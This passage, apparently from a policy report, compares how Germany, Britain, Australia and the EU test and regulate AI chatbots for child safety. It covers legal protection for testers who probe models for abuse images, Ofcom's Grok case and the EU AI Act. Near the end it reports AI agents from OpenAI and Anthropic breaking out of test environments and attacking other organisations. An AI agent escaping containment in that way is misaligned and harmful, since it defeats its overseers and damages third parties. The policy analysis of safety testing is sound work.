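Character.AI's new age limit is a much bigger change and addresses exactly what the German examiners found. But the company was under pressure from several sides, including a lawsuit by a Florida mother who holds it partly responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, so there is little basis for crediting the change to the German study of 60 bots. An age limit in the terms is also not enough on its own, since nobody checked whether users met the old limit of 16.

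Grok drew official attention in 2026 for other reasons. The European Commission opened proceedings against X in January over sexualised deepfakes, and Ofcom began its own investigation. The findings on extremist content and bullying came out four months later, so they cannot have caused those proceedings.

Only the BzKJ's examination ended in a formal decision by the body that carried it out. That case also involved the most clearly illegal content, on an obscure website whose operator offered little defence. Listing a site has legal consequences but does not take it offline, and the same open-source models are available to anyone who wants to build a similar site.

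CCDH, which has no powers, got quick responses from some of the largest companies in the world. Publicity and a partner like CNN probably explain this better than the quality of the evidence, since the more rigorous age audit had no comparable effect. Meta said it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified", which could mean anything from retraining a model to blocking a few phrases. Testing the same scenarios again in new words would distinguish the two. jugendschutz.net already rechecks illegal posts seven days after reporting them. It could give chatbot companies a similar deadline and publish the results of both rounds.

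## Legal permission to run dangerous tests

Testers can most directly prove that a chatbot can produce illegal material by getting it to do so, but they may commit a crime in the process. jugendschutz.net faced this problem when it tested companion chatbots in September 2025. Section 184b of the German criminal code bans sexual depictions of children under 14, and section 184c bans those of 14- to 17-year-olds. Both cover written text as well as pictures. *Charakter-Bots* reports that the testers took care not to generate anything that either section covers.

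The centre can handle existing abuse images because German law exempts people who possess them solely to carry out official or professional duties. That exception suits an analyst who checks a reported web page, but it is much less clear whether it would protect a tester who asks a chatbot to generate new images.

### What the German testers left untested

The testers could ask borderline questions but had to avoid prompting clearly criminal content. The centre therefore concluded only that the bots could "potentially" produce text that violates the two sections.

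Suppose two services both allow suggestive dialogue with a character who is a minor. One has a last filter that reliably blocks criminal text, and the other has none. A tester who stops early will give both the same bad report, although the second is far more dangerous. The tester also can't find out how often the last filter fails, or whether a user could get past it by asking for another reply.

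More precise testing makes the legal problem worse because it takes more requests and so produces more illegal material. If an image generator lets through 1% of banned requests, a tester who sends 10,000 of them will create about 100 illegal images.

### The British amendment of November 2025

British law creates the same difficulty, mainly for images. On 12 November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise chosen organisations to test AI models for child abuse images (UK government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). Two weeks later the minister responsible, Lord Hanson, told the House of Lords that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

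According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect testing methods. For example, a company can check that its filter recognises a banned request without letting the model answer, but that doesn't show what the model would produce if a differently worded request got through.

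The bill already contained a power to authorise tests for abuse images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained to the opposition that the amendment extended this power to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the details were left to later regulations because AI changes quickly, the conditions for testing will be technical, and the list of testers may need to change at short notice. The government also wanted the option of a criminal fine for authorised testers who seriously breach safety conditions, because the material is so sensitive. These are good reasons for flexibility, but deferring the details meant that Parliament voted on a testing regime without seeing most of its rules.

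### What the 199 and 426 reports count

The government supported its announcement with figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. Both numbers cover only January to October, and each report is a web page that may contain one image or many. The notes to the UK government announcement give other counts for the same months:

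| What the IWF counted, January to October | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages with AI-generated abuse material | 199 | 426 |
| Individual AI images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 |
| Of these, in the most severe category | 2,621 | 3,086 |
| Images of children aged up to two | 5 | 92 |

The number of pages more than doubled, while the number of images and videos fell by 14%. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) calls the 426 "pieces" of material, which makes it unclear whether they are pages or individual images and videos.

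Later figures show the trend more clearly. The IWF found 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports with realistic material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. That 2024 figure covers twelve months but is lower than the government's figure for ten, so the two series must use different definitions. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found more AI abuse images than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026).

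All these figures count what analysts found online. They don't show whether the images came from a mainstream product whose safeguards failed or from a model that offenders had altered on their own computers. Testing before release could do a lot to prevent images from mainstream products, but much less to prevent those from altered models.

### Who may test, and under what conditions

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to SHLA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets a minister make regulations creating a defence for people the government has authorised to test technology. The defence would apply only when they are investigating whether someone made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, or testing whether it can be used to create it.

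The Act does not restrict who can receive an authorisation. The government's announcement mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and the memorandum also mentions staff of government departments. AISI expects "a small number of organisations".

Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover. For England and Wales they include:

- making, sharing or possessing indecent images of children
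- making or possessing an AI model built or adapted to create such images
- possessing extreme pornography, or guidance on abusing children
- creating sexual deepfakes of adults, or sharing intimate images of them, without consent
- publishing obscene material, or sending it over a public network

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists. Nearly everything on these lists concerns sexual or obscene material. A tester who got a chatbot to write a terrorist manual would have no protection under this Act.

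The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation and let the minister change, suspend or withdraw it. They can make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine, and require testers to pay fees to recover the government's costs. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but the minister can then choose individual testers without Parliament's approval.

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they protect no one until the minister makes the regulations and then authorises someone. There is no sign of such regulations yet, so a developer that created an abuse image during a test would still risk prosecution. The new offence of making or possessing an abuse image generator, which carries up to five years in prison, was not in force in August 2026. It exempts the intelligence agencies, Ofcom's staff and people who help Ofcom with its online safety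 work, so Ofcom will not need the minister's permission to examine such a generator.

### Permission or duty

Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the amendment but told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional". Baroness Kidron, the founder of 5Rights, made the same objection in the Lords on 2 March 2026. The defence was "permission, not obligation", according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

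Her Amendment 209 would have required every provider of an online service, including large language models, to assess the risk of people using it to create abuse images. According to the text published by the UK Parliament, a provider regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days and reduce it within 14 days. Other providers would have reported to the National Crime Agency. Lord Clement-Jones, who supported the amendment, wanted companies to check their models before releasing them. Another peer added that a legal duty would make it easier for parents to win damages.

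The government had already rejected the idea in November. Lord Hanson argued that it would overburden Ofcom and the National Crime Agency and create legal uncertainty by duplicating the Online Safety Act. Lord Davies, for the opposition, sympathised with the aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if one was superficial (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not include the duty, but section 248 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services.

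Lady Kidron was right about the incentives against testing. A company that tests its model and finds that it produces abuse images has to fix the problem, may have to delay a release, and is left with a record that it knew about the problem. A company that doesn't test avoids all of this, so voluntary testing will appeal most to companies that are already careful.

But Lord Davies found a weakness in her amendment, which required an assessment rather than a test. Snap's first four assessments of My AI show how little a company can write and still consider an assessment complete. A better duty would require the developer of an image generator to have an authorised tester try to produce illegal images with it, and would set a minimum number of attempts and a published pass mark.

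Legal permission would have to come before any requirement to test, since the state can hardly order companies to do something for which it might prosecute them. There would also have to be enough testers. If ministers authorise five organisations and 200 developers need a test before each major release, developers will either wait a long time or get a very short test.

### Secure handling and the people left out

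An abuse image generated in a test can do the same damage as any other if it leaks, especially if it resembles a real child. The government promised to bring together experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing. AISI and the Home Office are to consult industry, charities, police and academics on the conditions.

Software could spare people from looking at most of the results, but AISI lists reliably detecting abuse images in a model's output as an unsolved technical problem, so some human checking will remain necessary. The safest storage rule would be to delete each image once a second examiner has confirmed the result, and to keep only the request, the model version and the verdict.

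Keeping the number of testers small makes leaks less likely, but it leaves people out. The official announcements do not mention journalists or university researchers as possible testers. The Act does not exclude them, but it mentions no appeal for applicants the minister turns down. A campaign group that has embarrassed the government and the industry might reasonably doubt that it would be approved. Fees could also discourage small charities.

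A more basic gap is that authorisation doesn't give a tester the right to access a model. If a developer refuses to let the IWF examine an unreleased image generator, the charity has to wait until the product is public. A developer can give its own staff access at any time, so the new power may mostly help with internal rather than external testing.

Even perfect tests before release would not be enough. AISI warns that offenders will keep misusing models after release, particularly models they can run on their own computers. The defence at least allows testers to study altered versions of these models. According to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), ministers can permit organisations to possess abuse image generators to find out what these tools can do.

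### Bans and lawsuits from companies

Most outside testers of AI never handle abuse images, and they are more likely to face legal trouble from a company than from the police. A persona test usually breaks a service's terms because the tester lies about their age. Trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards often breaks the terms too. The company can then sue or close the account, which ends the test.

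In 2023 X sued the campaign group CCDH over its research into hate speech on the platform. X argued that the group had broken the platform's terms by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. A university researcher without a legal department might well have abandoned the work after the first legal letter.

| Risk to the tester | Who can remove it | Would the British defence help? |
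|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in the UK for creating an abuse image | Parliament and ministers | Yes, if the tester is authorised |
| Prosecution in another country for the same image | That country's lawmakers | No |
| A closed account | The company | No |
| A lawsuit for breaking the terms | The company, or lawmakers | No |

In 2024 a group of AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers promise that people who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly will not be sued or lose their accounts. The researchers feared that without this promise, only testers chosen by the companies would dare to examine the models closely. The US Department of Justice took a similar step for computer security in 2022 by telling prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the federal hacking law.

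Companies can fairly reply that a researcher trying to extract dangerous instructions looks exactly like a criminal doing the same. They can't be expected to leave such an account open for a week while they investigate. But they could let researchers register beforehand, and they could have an independent reviewer decide quickly whether to restore a closed account.

Under a good-faith rule, a test's legality depends on what the tester did, whereas the British system requires testers to be approved in advance. A good-faith rule is better for most research, because nobody knows which outsider will find the next serious flaw. jugendschutz.net needed no special licence to test Grok with a bullying scenario, and requiring one would only have delayed the test. Advance approval makes sense when the output itself is dangerous to possess or share.

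### Tests for weapons-related knowledge

Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological or chemical weapon also have dangerous results, and parts of the British system would suit them. A list of named testers is the easiest part to copy, because few people have the expertise to judge the answers, and a government can vet them and inspect the rooms they work in. The list should include some testers whom the developers neither pay nor choose.

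A list of defined offences would be harder to transfer to weapons testing. An abuse image is illegal almost wherever it is found, but much of the knowledge behind a weapon is in ordinary chemistry and biology textbooks. Britain makes it a crime to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but people with a reasonable excuse, such as academic research, have a defence. A tester may therefore already be acting legally but be unable to tell in advance whether a court would agree. A law for weapons testing would need to describe the permitted activity, such as asking a model questions and grading its answers, and exclude making anything in a laboratory. The minister can amend the list in section 112, but the memorandum justifies that power on the ground that the law on prohibited images may change, and adding weapons offences would go well beyond that justification.

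Storage would need stricter controls for weapons tests than for images. Two examiners can agree within seconds that an image is illegal and then delete it. They may need days to decide whether a set of weapons instructions would work, and a regulator that doubts their verdict has to read the same text. The transcripts therefore have to be kept, perhaps on computers without an internet connection, and the regulator should read them on site instead of receiving copies. The test questions need protection too, because a good set reveals which steps experts consider difficult.

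Under the British Act, a tester who breaks their conditions can only be fined. A fine may be enough for a charity that stores a file carelessly, but not for someone who takes home working instructions for a pathogen. For weapons tests, the legal protection should end as soon as a tester removes material from the approved store, so that ordinary criminal law applies to whatever they do with it.

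## Which chatbots the laws reach, 2026

Permission to test a chatbot does little for a regulator that has no power over the company behind it. Such a gap became clear in Britain in January 2026, when people used the X account of xAI's chatbot Grok to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom could investigate X, where the images spread, but not xAI for making illegal images in Grok's separate app, because the Online Safety Act covers most AI-generated content only if users share it or find it through a search.

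### Nine months of investigating X

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied on time, and on 12 January Ofcom (2026) announced a formal investigation. Three days later X said it had stopped Grok's account from creating intimate images of people. Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images, even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

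Ofcom examines whether X took suitable precautions and does not decide which posts X must delete. These precautions include reassessing the risks before making a significant change to the service, such as adding an image generator that anyone can use in public replies.

Ofcom also ran its own test in February and March, when its researchers used Ofcom accounts and devices to study X and Grok on X. Digital Policy Alert calls this a behavioural audit. Ofcom has since extended the method. Its *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, announced research on AI chatbots and regular checks of social media and video services using accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 17. Campaign groups and jugendschutz.net were already running persona tests like these, but Ofcom can also legally demand a company's records when a result looks suspicious.

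On 14 October Ofcom stopped examining X's duties towards children to concentrate on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It did not decide whether X had broken those duties. Ofcom had found that some accounts without a verified age could open pornography on X under specific conditions. This flaw was unrelated to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it immediately. Ofcom had not yet reached even a provisional decision on illegal content.

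Ofcom reasonably dropped the children's duties to speed up the case, and it can return to them. But other platforms learned nothing about what the law requires when they let an AI account post pictures among teenagers.

### What Ofcom can demand and impose

The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom more ways to investigate a company than the German youth protection treaty gives the state media authorities. Ofcom can demand documents and data, and can fine a company that answers late, incompletely or inaccurately. It can require a company to demonstrate or test a feature while Ofcom's staff watch remotely. It can also commission a report from an outside expert at the company's expense. The last two powers would be especially useful for chatbots, because an expert could run thousands of conversations and examine the company's filters.

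In October 2026 X, Meta and TikTok challenged the scope of Ofcom's requests, and X called one of them "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). A chatbot company could object on similar grounds, since a popular product's logs contain an enormous number of private conversations. A request for a random sample with names removed would be easier to defend than a request for all the logs.

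If Ofcom finds a violation, it can order specific changes and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The £18 million limit applies to companies with revenue below £180 million, so a small companion app could in theory be fined more than its annual income. By January 2026, less than a year after the duties took effect, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines. One was against an AI "nudification" site, which produces fake nude pictures of people, for lacking robust age checks.

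In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. The German authorities also eventually tried to block Pornhub through internet providers, but they issued the orders themselves and had to defend them afterwards, whereas Ofcom has to convince a judge first.

Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, described the weaknesses of this procedure to a House of Lords committee in October. According to Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, Ofcom can apply for an order only while a service is breaking its duties, so a site can block British visitors when a case becomes serious and readmit them later. Ofcom also cannot get an order just because a company has ignored a fine, and debt collection is little threat to a foreign company with no assets in Britain. Even a temporary order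 requires nearly as much evidence as a permanent one.

Griffiths suggested allowing orders against services that could easily reopen, and orders that extend to copies of a site without another hearing. He also raised the idea of letting Ofcom itself impose temporary measures in urgent cases. The Italian regulator used such a power against Replika in 2023. An emergency power needs safeguards, such as an early expiry date and a fast appeal, and these matter more when the target is a social network that millions of people use to discuss politics.

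### When Grok's answers count

The Act covers services on which users encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

Even for a chatbot that meets one of the criteria, the Act covers only some of its output:

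| What the chatbot does | Does the Act cover the result? |
|---|---|
| Summarises pages it has just found on several websites | Yes, as search content |
| Makes an illegal picture that a user posts on X | Yes, as content that users share on X |
| Makes the same picture for one user, without searching | No, unless the picture is pornographic |
| Makes pornography for one user | Yes, but the duty is to keep children out |
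| Tells a user how to hide an eating disorder, without searching | No |

Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot how to hide an eating disorder from her parents. The Act's duties to protect children from harmful search results can apply if the chatbot searches a few websites before answering, but they do not apply if it produces the same answer from its training alone. The danger to the girl is the same in both cases, and she may not know whether the chatbot searched.

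The distinction made more sense when Parliament was thinking about platforms and search engines, because other people had written what users found there. The law could therefore regulate how that content reached users. A chatbot, however, can create harmful content itself, without passing it from one person to another.

Ofcom said it could not investigate Grok's standalone service for creating illegal images. It continued to question xAI and considered a case about whether the service kept children away from pornography. From 6 February, a user who created or requested a fake nude of a colleague was committing a crime, but the company still had no duty under the Online Safety Act to stop its product from making the image in a private chat.

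### Two other routes, through data and pornography

The ICO opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, covering how xAI developed Grok as well as how people used it. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data, so a company that lets users turn it into a fake nude has to explain why this use of her data is lawful and what safeguards it built. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* considers the ICO's investigation the more straightforward of the two British ones, because the questions are familiar from earlier data protection cases.

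This route lets a regulator reach the maker of a model, not just the platform that displays its pictures. It has also had wider effects. Ten AI developers had changed their data practices after talks with the ICO by October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). But data protection law deals only indirectly with dangerous answers. It gives the ICO a much stronger case over a fake nude of a real person than over a chatbot that gives a user bad advice about medicines, even if the advice does more harm.

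Ofcom based its case against Novi, a companion chatbot company, on pornography. Novi runs joi.com, which in late 2025 had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in Britain, according to Ofcom (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) lists concerns that the site lacked highly effective age checks and that Novi had not kept a written assessment of whether children could access it. The investigation began on 15 January and was still open in June.

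Ofcom's investigation of Novi largely concerns pornographic pictures, not whether a chatbot partner makes a lonely teenager dependent. If Novi removed every such picture but kept an affectionate character that messages users all day, much of the case would disappear. An examiner concerned about emotional attachment would have to rely on the product also breaking a rule about sex.

Ofcom has more influence where a company must write a risk assessment. In 2025 it reviewed 104 assessments, totalling more than 10,000 pages, and told 11 platforms it had serious concerns. Snapchat's first revision was still inadequate because it did not accurately reflect how likely illegal content was. After Ofcom threatened enforcement, Snapchat changed its risk ratings throughout. In the earlier My AI case, Snap had told the ICO that its "high" ratings were too high by mistake. Ofcom was therefore right to announce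 that it would now check whether the safeguards worked.

### A power to rewrite the Act

On 16 February the prime minister promised to bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. The result was section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 April, which inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act. Section 216A lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and with the use of AI to commit or assist certain serious offences.

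Section 216A defines an "AI service" broadly, as an internet service with any part that can generate AI content, however small the share of that content. Ministers can make regulations that give providers of these services the same duties as social networks or search engines, such as assessing risks and removing illegal material, and that extend Ofcom's powers over information, fines and enforcement to them. The regulations can cover foreign services with sufficient links to Britain, treat different kinds of AI differently, and exempt some of them. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

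Ministers can therefore bring almost any online AI product under Ofcom's supervision, but chatbot companies have no new duties until ministers use that power. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) says the Act "only lays the groundwork". Soon after the prime minister's promise, Macfarlanes wrote that the loophole had been identified and addressed in weeks. But on 8 December, eleven months after Ofcom first contacted X, the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to close the loophole (DCMS, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

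The UK plan covers chatbots, image and video generators, and coding tools, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). The consultation runs until late January 2027, so new duties are very unlikely to begin before then. The government must report its progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless it has presented draft regulations by then.

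There is a case for taking time. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons argued that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he already considered too prescriptive. A duty to take down illegal content swiftly is clear for a social network, where a post stays online until somebody removes it. But a chatbot's answer may exist only in one conversation, and the harm has already happened by the time anyone complains. The equivalent duty would be to prevent similar answers in future, and the regulations would have to specify how reliably.

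Another problem is that many offences depend on intent, and a chatbot has none in the legal sense. The Online Safety Act requires companies that judge content from bots to consider the intent of the person who controls the bot. When a chatbot answers a user privately, the controller could be the company that trained the model, the business that wrote its instructions or the user who asked the question. Ministers will probably have to amend the Act's provisions on bots, which section 216A allows them to do.

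The more serious limit is that Section 216A covers only illegal content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* points out that chatbots can also produce dangerous content that breaks no law, and that such content is a particular risk to children. A separate law of the same date, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, lets ministers make online services exclude children below a certain age or restrict particular features, for example with time limits or curfews. Ministers could use that power to keep a 12-year-old out of a companion app, but it is less suited to making the app safer for a 16-year-old who is allowed to use it.

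Some members of Parliament wanted criminal penalties instead. On 18 March the House of Lords approved an offence of developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content, although the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*). Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* says the final Act contains an offence for chatbots that produce banned content, whereas Osborne Clarke describes new offences only for generators of child abuse images and fake intimate images.

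The offences for image generators depend on what a tool is for. The offence on child abuse images applies to tools made or adapted to create them. This works well for a model that somebody has retrained for that purpose, because such a model has no innocent use. The offence probably doesn't cover an ordinary image generator with poor filters, because its developer built it to draw everything. The law therefore also needs a duty to prevent misuse of general-purpose models.

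### Whose words an AI answer is in Germany

The German treaty sorts material by its effect on minors, so it matters less whether a pornographic story came from a novelist, another user or a chatbot. But the authorities still need to know which company is responsible for it. The KJM obtained a legal opinion on generative AI in 2023, well before the state media authorities had to decide this for two of the most widely used products.

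In July 2026 their licensing commission, the ZAK, decided that answers from the AI search engine Perplexity and the AI Overviews that Google shows above its ordinary search results are the providers' own content. A company is responsible from the start for its own material that it publishes, but it is generally not liable for illegal material it merely stores for others until it learns of it.

A Google AI summary could combine half-sentences from five websites into a dangerous diet for teenagers that none of the sites recommended. A regulator that treated the summary as other people's content would then have nobody to hold responsible. Google chose the model, the sources it could draw on and the summary's place at the top of the page, and only Google can stop the summary from appearing again.

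German law fines a company for a banned item only if it acted at least carelessly, so a provider with thorough tests and good filters would still have a defence when a rare bad answer got through. A company could object that it cannot check billions of answers before anyone reads them, and that a publisher's duties assume an editor. This is a fair argument for limiting penalties, but the company would still be responsible for the answers.

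Companion chatbots are a harder case. On Character.AI, users write the descriptions of most characters, but the company's model produces the replies. If a character described as a strict teacher starts making sexual advances, the reply looks like the company's content, even though a user created the character. It would make sense to hold the company responsible for the reply from the start, and for the description once it knows about it. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility for its model's behaviour by letting users write one sentence of the instructions.

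Even when a company is responsible for what its chatbot says, it can be unclear which country may act against it. Google's European base is in Ireland, so a German order against it could face the same objections under EU law that stopped the blocking of Pornhub.

### The usage risks missing from the list

The federal expert commission on youth protection found in 2026 that the law does not list AI functions among its usage risks. Some of the listed risks describe part of what a companion chatbot does. An app that charges for more intimate messages has a purchase function, and one that sends a sad message whenever the user stays away encourages excessive use. But a teenager can become dependent on a chatbot without spending money or using it for many hours a day.

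The federal Youth Protection Act lists these risks only as examples, so examiners could already consider a chatbot's simulated friendship. Relying on that would be risky, because a company whose product received a higher age rating for an unlisted AI function would argue that the law does not mention it. In the JusProg case, the KJM lost the first round in court after it demanded that a filter work on several operating systems, a requirement the treaty did not mention. Adding AI functions to the list would be a small change, and publishers would also know what to disclose before release. The entry should name the behaviour, for example "simulating a personal relationship", because "use of AI" would include a chess opponent and a spell-checker.

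The commission also proposed a minimum age of 13 for companion chatbots. This would give parents and app stores a clear rule, but a limit of 13 is harder to check than one of 18. Germans do not have to own an identity card until they are 16, so many children have no easy way to prove their age if a face scan wrongly rejects them.

Under the assumptions of the earlier face-scan example, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, about 21% of 11-year-olds would pass a threshold of 13. Raising the threshold to 16 would cut that to 2.3%, but it would also refuse about 79% of 14-year-olds, who are allowed to use the service. Better age estimates or parental confirmation could reduce both errors. An age limit alone would not restrict what the company offers 13- to 17-year-olds, so the law should also include rules on romantic characters, memory and messages designed to bring users back.

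### Australia names the product

Australia chose the most direct wording. Under its Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations write codes for different parts of the internet, and the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers codes that protect users adequately. Registration makes a code binding, even on companies that did not help write it. This is also co-regulation, but unlike in Germany, membership does not protect a company from the regulator.

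In September 2025 Australia's eSafety commissioner registered codes that expressly cover AI companion chatbots. They require services to keep children away from sexual material, serious violence, and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The rules for companion chatbots took effect in March 2026, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The regulator can enforce them without first showing that a companion chatbot is a search engine or that its users share pictures with each other.

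In October 2025, before the codes took effect, the commissioner sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies: Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Glimpse.AI, Chai Research and Chub AI. The notices required them to explain how they were protecting children from harm, including sexually explicit conversations and encouragement of suicide. Companies that did not respond faced penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

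Such notices can reveal facts that persona testers cannot see, such as how many people work on safety or what the company does when a user mentions suicide. They are relatively quick because the regulator doesn't have to suspect a particular violation first. The answers have the same weakness as a risk assessment, since the company describes its own safeguards. The regulator could check whether the description is accurate by running a few dozen test conversations alongside each notice.

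### Which wording would last

The three countries offer several ways to decide which products a law covers:

| Basis of the rule | Example | What it handles well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How content reaches people | Britain's rules for platforms and search | Illegal posts that spread | Private answers |
| What the content is | Germany's treaty tiers | Text or pictures from any source | Harm from a relationship |
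| What the service can do | Britain's definition of an AI service | New kinds of generator | Models that people run offline |
| The name of the product | Australia's companion chatbots | A known danger | Similar products with another name |

A homework app built on a general-purpose model might explain fractions, remember what pupils tell it and, after an update, begin telling pupils that it missed them and asking about their friends. If the app does not search the web, Britain's present rules on private answers do not cover it. A German examiner who reads the messages one by one may find none that harms minors. Whether Australia's rules for companion chatbots apply would depend on whether an examiner looks at the app's behaviour or its app store description.

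The duties could apply to any service that simulates a continuing personal relationship, whatever the company calls it. Because this rule is defined by behaviour, it would cover the homework app as soon as the update arrived. Borderline cases would be disputed, because a customer service bot also remembers people's names. The regulator could settle many of them by publishing examples, which it could update without Parliament changing the law.

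Naming a product is still faster in an emergency. If thousands of children start using a new kind of AI toy before Christmas, a regulator can add "AI toys" to a code much faster than lawyers can agree on a general definition. The entry should expire after a few years unless the regulator renews it, so that the code doesn't accumulate products nobody uses any more.

Of the definitions in the table, the British definition of an AI service is the best starting point for general-purpose AI because it does not depend on today's types of product. It covers chatbots, video generators and coding assistants as soon as they appear online. This broad definition should determine only whom the regulator can question and examine. If it also triggered every duty, a museum with a small chatbot would have the same duties as OpenAI. The heavier duties could depend on what tests show a service can do and how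 many people use it.

Even that definition covers only internet services. It leaves out a model that a company is still testing on its own computers and a copy that somebody has downloaded and runs at home, because neither is a service for the public. Yet before release, a model can help its developer's staff do something dangerous, or an outsider may steal it. To cover those cases, a law has to apply to the developer and the model as well as the service.

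## Inspection of general-purpose AI in 2026

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, whatever products use them. Its rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Every developer must document its model. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

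The Commission was preparing its first cases within about four months of getting its powers. They concern incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without asking a person before each step.

### The Commission's powers over models

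Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can begin by demanding documents and answers from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give the examiners access, for instance through a programming interface (API), and the Commission can also ask for source code. It can then require the developer to correct a violation or reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

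The Commission therefore has the direct access that the German youth protection treaty does not grant, and it can fine a developer that refuses to provide it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If all its revenue counted, the same company could face up to €800 million from the ICO, €1.2 billion under the Digital Services Act and €2 billion from Ofcom. Oddly, the law for the most powerful models has the lowest maximum of the four, although losing the European market could cost a developer far more than any of these fines.

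The European Commission has more enforcement power than capacity to use it. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had 140 staff before the enforcement powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. According to the Commission, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the office to systemic risks and advise it on how to evaluate models. The Commission is also setting up an EU evaluation capacity that will cover cybersecurity, but does not expect it to be working until 2027. Until then, officials who want to repeat a developer's most difficult tests will probably have to hire people who can run them.

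The act also requires developers to evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. But no authority has to approve these models, so a developer can release one as soon as it has finished its tests and paperwork.

The AI Act has few provisions specific to children. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age. Stephan Dreyer explains in his chapter in Weßel and von Gross that it otherwise leaves most assessments to the companies and does not address the risks of a user's relationship with a chatbot. Developers of the largest models must act if they find that a model poses particular risks to minors, which gives them little reason to look hard. The Digital Services Act has better rules for minors, but according to Dreyer the Commission thinks it can apply that law to ChatGPT only because ChatGPT also searches the web. A companion chatbot that doesn't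 search the web could fall outside it, much as private answers fall outside Britain's Online Safety Act.

Germany's youth protection authorities will not fill this gap soon. The Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), a draft media treaty that the states plan to sign by January 2027, would make the state media authorities supervisors under the AI Act only where media companies use AI for journalism or advertising. The draft does adopt the margin of assessment from co-regulation. Before acting against a newspaper publisher, an authority would have to hear the German Press Council, a self-regulatory body, and the council's opinion would be binding unless the opinion exceeded that margin.

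### Two escapes and the research exemption

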